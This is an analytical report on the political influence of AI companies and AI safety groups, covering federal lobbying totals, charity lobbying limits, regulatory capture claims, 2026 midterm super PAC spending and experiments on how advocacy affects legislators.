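Lobbying reports omit most research, advertising and grant-making, and all election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and other political groups before the 2026 midterms.

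### How much a charity may lobby

A 501(c)(3) charity can ask the IRS to judge its lobbying by a fixed spending limit, under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its charitable purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of anything above that.

A safety charity that spends $3 million a year may spend up to $300,000 of it, or a tenth of its budget, on lobbying. The first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and the remaining $1.5 million of spending allows another $75,000. The charity may spend no more than a quarter of its lobbying limit urging the public to contact legislators. The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches once it spends $17 million a year. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax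 exemption if it regularly exceeds the limit by more than half.

The other $2.7 million can still pay for briefings and reports that tax law does not count as lobbying, so a charity with small lobbying totals may be very active in Washington. The Center for AI Safety also has a 501(c)(4) arm, its Action Fund, which is not subject to the limit.

### Companies and safety groups compared

Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company filing reported by Infobae (2026). That quarterly total was more than the Center for AI Policy had needed for a whole year.

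Meta has long spent several times as much on lobbying as the newer AI companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Meta's 2025 total at $26.29 million, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

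The available spending totals for safety groups cover different periods. Legis1 (2026) reviewed the filings of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, in early 2026 and found that it had spent $2.81 million since April 2024. Congress.wiki lists $90,000 for Encode over three quarterly reports, all filed by one outside firm.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Average per quarter |
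|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | Nearly 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 | 1.2 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | – | – | – | – | 0.35 to 0.40 (April 2024 to early 2026) |
| Encode | – | – | – | – | 0.03 (three quarters) |

The companies' averages cover January to September 2026. The table leaves out the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI because comparable totals were not available. If each of the three spent as much as Americans for Responsible Innovation, all five groups together would spend at most about $1.6 million a quarter, less than Anthropic spends alone.

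The gap in spending on AI safety rules is smaller than these totals suggest, because the companies lobby on many other subjects. Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, privacy and energy. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon during the first quarter of 2026 over how the military could use its models, and its lobbying report for that quarter listed defence procurement and "acceptable use policy" among its topics.

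This also makes it hard to divide the money into two sides. Anthropic outspends OpenAI and supports stricter state laws than OpenAI does, though an unknown part of its budget goes to defending its own contracts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he said in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

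### Why two totals for the third quarter of 2026 disagree

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. The companies' own reports add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributed the difference to the companies' accounting methods. Different methods make the figures hard to compare, but they can't explain the gap, because the three reported totals add up to the same sum whatever definition each company used.

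POGO probably counted some of the money twice by adding reports from outside lobbying firms to the totals reported by the companies that hired them. Under the disclosure rules, a company's own total should already include what it pays such firms. Congress.wiki lists four reports by the Nickles Group for Nvidia, totaling $320,000, and four by the Aquia Group for Anthropic, totaling $240,000.

The figures support this explanation. POGO found a 23 percent rise from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. The companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. The gap between the two totals is about $1.7 million in both quarters, as one would expect if POGO had added fees paid to outside firms on steady contracts.

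Nvidia's figures fit even more closely. Infobae reports that the company spent $6.04 million in the first three quarters of 2026, with a 53.5 percent increase between the second and third quarters. Nvidia's own reports total $4.69 million, with a 72 percent increase. Adding $450,000 of outside fees to each quarter would bring the total to $6.04 million and the increase to 53 percent.

The safer total is $5.8 million, though none of this proves how POGO calculated its own. The Verge also reached $5.8 million from the filings, according to Exame. Spending rose sharply whichever total is used. The $2.81 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation may have the same flaw, since the group had paid three outside firms $980,000.

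### Counting lobbyists

For *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying records for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, had reported working on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022.

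Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies or their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. Unions, universities and advocacy organisations of every kind shared the other 18 percent, so safety groups accounted for a small part of that share.

The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI even once in a year, whatever else they worked on. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists by this measure, six more than Google. The search also misses people. Tanglis and O'Grady note that a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been working on data centres.

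The number of organisations also depends on the search terms. Tanglis and O'Grady found more than 1,000 clients lobbying on AI in 2025, while an analysis by the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets, published in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found 774 organisations. Both found that the increase began in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The Center for AI Policy had two lobbyists. A company with 50 lobbyists can keep in touch with every relevant committee and still send someone to a meeting at short notice.

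### More spending does not mean more influence

Lobbying totals measure effort, but not its effect on policy. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in corporate lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress had passed no major AI regulation by early 2026, but the number of lobbyists doesn't establish that lobbying was the cause. Most bills fail with or without opposition, and the president also opposed regulation.

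Nvidia looks like a better example of effective lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025. By the end of 2025 it had approval to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers had dropped a proposed restriction on such sales from the annual defence bill. Lobbying may have helped, but so may the chief executive's conversations with the president, or the administration's wish to export more American technology. Bloomberg Government describes technology executives pressing for more chip exports at a televised White House meeting that December. The spending figures in quarterly lobbying reports don't measure the effect of such meetings.

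Lobbying spending can also rise because a company is losing. Anthropic more than quadrupled its first-quarter lobbying spending during its fight with the Pentagon. In the next quarter it spent almost $2 million, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to take models offline. Anthropic probably hired more help because it was in trouble, so the combination of higher spending and poor results doesn't show that lobbying hurt it.

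Advocates with little money sometimes win too. Congress rejected preemption of state AI laws twice in 2025, even though several of the largest lobbying spenders opposed state regulation. These defeats don't show that money is irrelevant, because governors and state legislators also opposed preemption, and company lobbyists may be most effective on obscure clauses that nobody else is watching.

To measure the effect of lobbying money, a researcher would need to compare similar decisions on which a company spent different amounts for reasons unrelated to its chances of winning. Lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each decision or why it spent that amount.

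### Who pays the safety groups

Grant records help trace the money behind safety groups. A US foundation must list its grants in its yearly tax return, but the return may become public a year or more after the money was spent. Gifts from individuals usually leave no such record.

The largest known funder is Moskovitz and Tuna's Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another important donor. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

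The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) traces some of this money and treats it as evidence of a partisan campaign. It notes that Omidyar and Moskovitz are major donors to liberal causes, and that two senior people at the Secure AI Project, a group that promotes state AI laws, used to work for Open Philanthropy. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. That group and Encode both replied that they work with legislators from both parties, and all the bills the article describes had Republican sponsors.

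The *Examiner*'s evidence about state lobbying is more useful. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same firm in Nebraska in early January 2026, days before a Republican legislator introduced an AI safety bill they supported. They had also registered lobbyists in Utah before a very similar bill appeared there. The timing shows they were involved early, and the similarity suggests a common template. Neither shows who approached whom, though the Secure AI Project says much of the interest comes from the officials themselves.

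The two groups together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in about ten weeks. Encode reports spending an average of $30,000 a quarter on federal lobbying, so looking only at Washington would miss a large part of its work.

### Do safety rules protect the leading developers?

Critics often say that safety advocacy helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. They call this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. In their account, a leading AI company welcomes strict rules because its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them.

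Suppose a law requires every developer to buy a safety audit that costs $5 million a year. The audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% at a start-up with $20 million. The start-up might close, and the large company would then gain from the rule despite having to follow it too.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). He also said the company employed staff close to the Democrats to lobby for the Biden administration's AI agenda.

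Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement the same month that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption Anthropic had argued for. In the audit example, such an exemption would spare the start-up entirely.

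The reply is convincing about start-ups, but Anthropic has other rivals. Amodei has also visited Senator Elizabeth Warren to support a ban on sending Nvidia's powerful chips to China. That ban would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. Rules against releasing a model's parameters to the public would also hurt companies that give their models away, while Anthropic sells access to its own. Amodei may sincerely think such rules are necessary and still profit from them. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the illegal sellers who made money from the ban.

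If Anthropic's warnings are a strategy to win favourable rules, they have also hurt the company considerably. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that the export controls of June 2026 followed government concerns about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Fable model. The warnings could still be self-interested, since strategies can backfire, but this suggests that raising fears is an unreliable way to gain an advantage over competitors.

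The charge of serving Anthropic is weaker against safety groups. It is hard to see how Anthropic would profit from the lawsuit against it that Irreplaceable and the Alliance for Secure AI joined, or from the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. Safety groups that ask only for audits or incident reports are closer to Anthropic's position, but agreement alone does not show that they are serving the company.

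The developers' own lobbying is another reason to doubt the charge. If strict rules reliably helped companies beat rivals, the richest companies should be asking for them. Henshall (2024) reported that large technology companies sounded open to regulation in public but tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules in private meetings. The pattern seems to have continued. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in July 2026 that AI companies' lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, which would spare it from stricter state laws.

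Critics have a better case when they point to funding. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, and both Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic. A group that depends on any of these funders might hesitate to demand rules that would seriously damage the company, even if nobody asked it to hold back. Grant records can show that a group has such a funder, but to show that the funding mattered, a critic would need to find a demand the group dropped or softened because of it.

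In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts what regulatory capture would look like in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it or steer it towards some goals at the expense of others. The last concern resembles Deborah Raji's worry about the neglect of present harms. The experts' main concerns did not include Sacks's version of regulatory capture, in which a company seeks heavy rules to crush small rivals.

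When the experts described how companies exert influence, 15 of the 17 also mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies help decide which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned their influence on the media. These are the opinions of a small group, and the interviews could not measure how well any of the methods worked. Of these methods, only direct advocacy regularly produces a lobbying report, so if the experts are right, a company could cut its reported lobbying to zero and keep much of its influence.

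## What the 2026 election spending shows

Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent about $14 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The two main AI campaign networks spent at least $117 million on the midterm elections, and one of them campaigns for stricter safety rules. Election results are hard to interpret as evidence of influence, even though they are public and exact, because candidates win and lose for many reasons besides who paid for advertising.

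### How election money can influence policy

A network can try to change who sits in Congress by paying for advertising to help elect candidates who share its views, expecting them to support the bills it wants. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the role of money in politics, argues that such spending shapes who takes part when Congress drafts new laws. But one new member among 435 in the House seldom decides a vote.

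The networks can also use their spending to warn politicians who are already in office. If a network spends millions against a state legislator who wrote an AI law, a senator considering a similar bill may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, who thinks both networks want to send such signals. In his view, Leading the Future wants politicians to expect attacks if they push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to expect help.

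Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake put $200 million into the 2024 elections and that a major cryptocurrency bill then became law.

### Who funds the networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, wants a single national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The super PAC funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Late in the campaign the network added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres.

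Public First wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to preempt state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. It has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group.

Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action in February 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million the group had raised, which would be twice the February gift. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the network.

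*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. This condition may make little difference, because if Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Outsiders can't check how far this happened. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), which tracks federal campaign filings, shows that Public First Action gave $15.4 million of the $20.7 million the super PAC raised, but the filings don't name the people who gave that money to Public First Action.

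The two networks are rivals, but their positions partly overlap. CNBC notes that both support some regulation, including protections for children online. Carson also accepts preemption if Congress passes comprehensive rules.

Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, also wants stronger AI regulation but spends much less. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group spent over $1 million on campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost.

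### Why the win rates mislead

Both networks claimed success after the election. According to NDTV Profit, Public First said it had spent over $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races, including a Senate race in Mississippi, still too close to call.

These spending totals cover more than congressional races. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million of independent expenditures by Leading the Future, meaning money spent for or against candidates without their involvement. Figures from two other reports add up to a similar amount, with $27.4 million for the primaries (UA.News) and about $10 million for the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The rest of the $54 million includes over $2 million for the Florida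 governor's race.

Stan also reports that all AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on congressional races. Excluding Leading the Future, the others spent less than $42 million. If the count is complete, at least $21 million of Public First's $63 million went to things other than congressional races, such as issue advertising or gifts to other committees.

Public First's candidates won 59 percent of their races and Leading the Future's won at least 85 percent. A gap of about this size could arise from the choice of races alone, so it does not show that Leading the Future spent its money better. Suppose that, regardless of spending, favourites in safe seats win 95 percent of the time and candidates in close races win half the time. A network that backs 40 safe candidates and eight in close races should expect 38 + 4 = 42 wins out of 48, or 88 percent. A network that backs four safe candidates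 and 13 in close races should expect 3.8 + 6.5 = 10.3 wins out of 17, or 61 percent.

The mix of seats in this example is invented, but Leading the Future did back many likely winners. It supported Kevin Hern, the front-runner in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that networks give small sums to near-certain winners to buy loyalty and improve the networks' own record. This can be a sensible way to gain access to future members, but it provides little evidence about whether the money wins elections.

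Leading the Future backed Flint and two other Republicans in contested primaries in districts that looked reliably Republican (Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). Spending in such a primary may decide who goes to Congress, and the November result would not show that influence.

Win rates also count every candidate equally, but Jobs and Democracy PAC spent 81 percent of its money on one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost.

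### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and a month later Leading the Future made him its first target. Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second.

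Reports of the spending differ mainly because they were compiled on different dates and include different groups. The first row below comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) and the second from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*. The third comes from the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big each filed with the Federal Election Commission. The last uses the later totals from Transformer and Citation Needed, which also draw on the commission's data.

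| Spending up to | Public First's Democratic arm, for Bores ($ million) | Think Big, against Bores ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| 4 June | 3.01 | 4.17 |
| 9 June | 3.90 | 6.47 |
| Final | 15.03 | 8.2 |

Public First spent about $11 million, almost three-quarters of its total, in the last two weeks, so any report from early June would have given a much lower figure.

Rogelberg's figure of $19 million for Bores is higher because it includes other groups. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $1.9 million by 4 June, and Dream NYC had spent $0.6 million. Adding these to Public First's final total gives $17.5 million, and further spending in June could account for the rest. Sledge puts the two main networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than the final row. The reason for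 the difference is unclear.

AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. He lost to Lasher, who had been the favourite, so the defeat doesn't prove that the money spent for him was useless. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, and the retiring congressman and the governor endorsed him. Bores was far behind when the attacks began (Weigel 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Michigan Public reported shortly before the vote that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have made Bores better known. He might have done worse if both networks had stayed out of the race.

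The primary was also a poor test of what voters thought about AI rules. One attack ad was about work that Bores's former employer, the data company Palantir, did for the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had never worked on that contract (City & State, 2026). His fundraising may also have been a weakness. City & State (2026) found that almost half of his donations came from California, with slightly more from Berkeley than from Manhattan.

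Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores, so Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress but got another supporter of regulation in his place. The attack on Bores makes more sense as a warning. By the time of the primary, the group supported the RAISE Act because Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated weaker reporting requirements and lower penalties. CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had wanted a stronger version.

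The attack also helped its opponents raise money. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against the spending on races like this one (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman cancelled plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

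### Wiener, Rutinel and South Carolina

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had also written major state AI laws, in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, who already represented San Francisco in the state senate. Rutinel defeated the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, whom Public First spent about $600,000 to oppose. Larsen's group had spent $977,000 for Rutinel in the primary. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign.

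These wins weaken Leading the Future's warning, because they show that a politician could write an AI law and still reach Congress. But they are weak evidence that Public First's spending helps win elections. It spent 25 times as much supporting Bores as opposing Evans, but got the result it wanted only in Evans's race in Colorado.

Money more plausibly made a difference in Valerie Foushee's North Carolina primary. Public First spent $1.6 million to support her, and she narrowly beat a progressive challenger. Both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing to the Democrats could not have decided the race. But Foushee was the incumbent and might have won without the spending. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her seat may matter more for AI policy than a new member's would.

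In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Early reports put this spending at $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's later count is $5.2 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

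The industry's support may have made that nickname more damaging. But Leading the Future may also have spent so much because Graham was already in trouble, much as Anthropic spent more on lobbying during its fight with the Pentagon. Building the Future, which paid for part of the campaign, did not start advertising until mid-October.

### The Democratic swing and anger about data centres

Stan notes that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. Public First's Democrats also did better than its Republicans, so party seems to have mattered more than which network paid. The defeat of Gomez, a sitting Democrat, is an exception, though the spending against him may not have caused it.

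Voters were also angry about data centres and rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

Only months earlier, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. Concern may have grown after the summer's cyberattacks, but the questions also differed. Voters in the later poll could call several issues a major factor, while Blue Rose ranked issues against each other. Neither poll separates fear of losing control of AI from anger about electricity bills, so a vote against data centres does not necessarily show support for safety audits.

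A network's win rate also depends on which candidates it backs. Kovacevich points out that AI networks usually back incumbents, who usually win. A network that picks strong candidates would have an impressive record even if its advertising persuaded nobody.

### What a credible estimate would need

A network could measure its effect on votes by randomly choosing which neighbourhoods receive its mailers and comparing the results. It is unlikely to randomise its spending across whole races, because it would have to withhold support from some candidates it wants to elect. Researchers could instead compare races that had similar forecasts before the money arrived, but where the network spent heavily in only some of them for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances, such as the price of television time.

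The two main networks together backed 65 candidates, a small sample for this purpose, and many of those races weren't close. Advertising that shifts the margin by two percentage points can change the winner only in races that would otherwise end within two points.

Even if spending changes who wins, it may not change policy. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. To find out whether support affects how members vote, a researcher would need to compare members who received it with similar members who did not.

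The warning effect is even harder to measure. A researcher could check whether members who feared an expensive primary became less willing to sponsor AI bills after the attack on Bores, compared with members who had little to fear. But anger about AI may have made members more willing to sponsor them. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, said in a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit that members would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Still, an AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, so the group may need to make only a few senators cautious to stop one.

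## What experiments on legislators show

Political scientists can create a comparison group by randomly choosing which legislators hear from an advocate. Ordinary staff meetings and election results don't provide one. Suppose an advocate tosses a coin for each of 400 congressional offices, briefs the 200 or so that come up heads and leaves the rest alone. The two groups should have similar shares of Democrats, committee members and aides who already worry about AI, and should also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If the briefed offices then co-sponsor more AI bills, and the gap is too large to be luck, the briefing caused it.

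Ordinary surveys can't separate causes in this way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two surveys, each of about 500 elected local officials, from spring 2022 and spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two and AI began to attract far more attention, so a change in the officials' answers would not show which event or advocate had caused it.

### Emails to state legislators about AI

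The experiment closest to AI safety advocacy took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails gave only the think tank's background. The emails also varied in whether they stressed ethics or technological competition.

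Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for a webinar for legislators, or attended it. Expert information raised this engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. They conclude that stories worked as well as expertise. Legislators also engaged equally with the ethical and economic emails.

Both percentages are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 5 percent of the control offices engaged, an increase of 34 percent would bring the share to 6.7 percent, or 17 more offices in every thousand. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) calls the stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but a click doesn't show agreement, since a legislator who thought the think tank was wrong might also have opened the fact sheet out of curiosity.

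Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI. The same emails sent in 2026 might therefore get a weaker response, since many more legislators have already heard from someone about AI.

Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four quick experiments in which state legislators, their staff and federal staff received emailed fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19 and police violence. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line, and choosing recipients by their committee, most often improved engagement.

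### Whether donors get better meetings

Getting an aide to open an email is easier than getting a meeting with somebody senior. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donors get such meetings more easily. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, requested meetings with 191 House members of one party who had not co-sponsored a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen CREDO members in each district, all of them campaign donors, had agreed to attend.

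The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar ideology, seniority and environmental voting records, then picked one office from each group at random. The email to that office described the visitors as "active political donors". The emails to the other two called them "concerned constituents" and were otherwise identical. None of the emails claimed that the visitors had donated to the member being contacted.

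The member or the chief of staff took the meeting in eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5 percent) and three of the 127 that did not (2.4 percent). Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff raises the shares to 18.8 and 5.5 percent. If knowing about the donations made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The evidence that members themselves were more willing to meet donors is weaker, because a gap the size of the one for members alone would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

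The donor label did not increase the total number of meetings. About 52 percent of the offices that saw it agreed to a meeting, compared with 57 percent of the others. But the label did lead to meetings with more senior people. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were so few senior meetings. Kalla and Broockman also acknowledge that offices may have read the label as a sign that CREDO cared more than usual about this bill.

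Only nine of the 191 members co-sponsored the bill during the experiment, and the rate was the same in both groups. Several of the nine had never answered CREDO's request. The numbers are too small to show whether better meetings win more support, and the House never voted on the bill.

### Researchers who ask what an office needs

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested a programme that started by asking congressional staff what they wanted to know, whereas most advocates arrive with a request. The trial began in 2019 with 96 offices and concerned child and family policy. Programme staff interviewed each office in the assisted group, matched it with a team of researchers trained by the programme, and arranged meetings. The researchers could write summaries, testify or comment on draft bills, but they did not lobby. The comparison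 offices received public research material.

Over the next six months, offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3 percent more of the assisted offices than of the comparison offices introduced a bill with such language. The two groups had not differed on this measure in the six months before the trial, and they were about equally likely to introduce any child and family bill. The programme therefore seems to have changed what some bills contained rather than how many offices introduced one.

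The size of the change is much less certain. A standard error measures how much an estimate tends to vary by chance, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. If 23.3 percent means percentage points, and each group had about 46 offices, the standard error is roughly 10 points. The true effect could then be as small as 4 points or as large as 42. The measure is also broad, because a bill could count if it called for new studies, even if it didn't use existing ones.

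The survey results are weaker. Assisted staff rated research as 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for drafting a specific policy or winning an argument about one. The one positive result was barely statistically significant and would not remain so after a strict correction for testing three outcomes. Staff also knew the purpose of the study, so those who had received free help may have given favorable answers out of politeness.

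The programme also affected the researchers. The trial also randomly assigned 226 of them to either the programme's support or an ordinary training course. Those who took only the course had less contact with policymakers as the trial went on, while those with support maintained theirs. Safety groups that want scientists to visit Congress may need to arrange the meetings for them.

### Lobbyists who supply information

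In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer studied something closer to ordinary lobbying. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 to test whether a lobbyist can win legislators' public support for a bill by explaining it to them. The three lobbyists who took part already had good relationships with legislators.

In a southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues visited legislators in their offices and briefed each of them on four bills that researchers had drawn at random from a list of 16. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to a different random group. The researchers then checked which legislators co-sponsored the bills. In a northern state, a college's lobbyist and later the president of a trade association emailed legislators about higher education funding and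 asked them to tweet their support.

The estimates in the table adjust for the popularity of the bills that each group happened to hear about. They also include every legislator whom the researchers assigned to a briefing, even the few who never had one.

| Who supplied the information | Support without it | Support with it | Estimated effect in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
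| Caucus staff member, 2016 | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Trade association president, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbyists made a measurable difference. Legislators who received the college lobbyist's research report in both years were no more supportive than those who never received it. But the two college experiments measured only the effect of the report, not of the request to tweet, because the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet and sent the report to a random half. The trade association's experiment avoided this problem by not contacting the comparison group, but nobody in either group tweeted.

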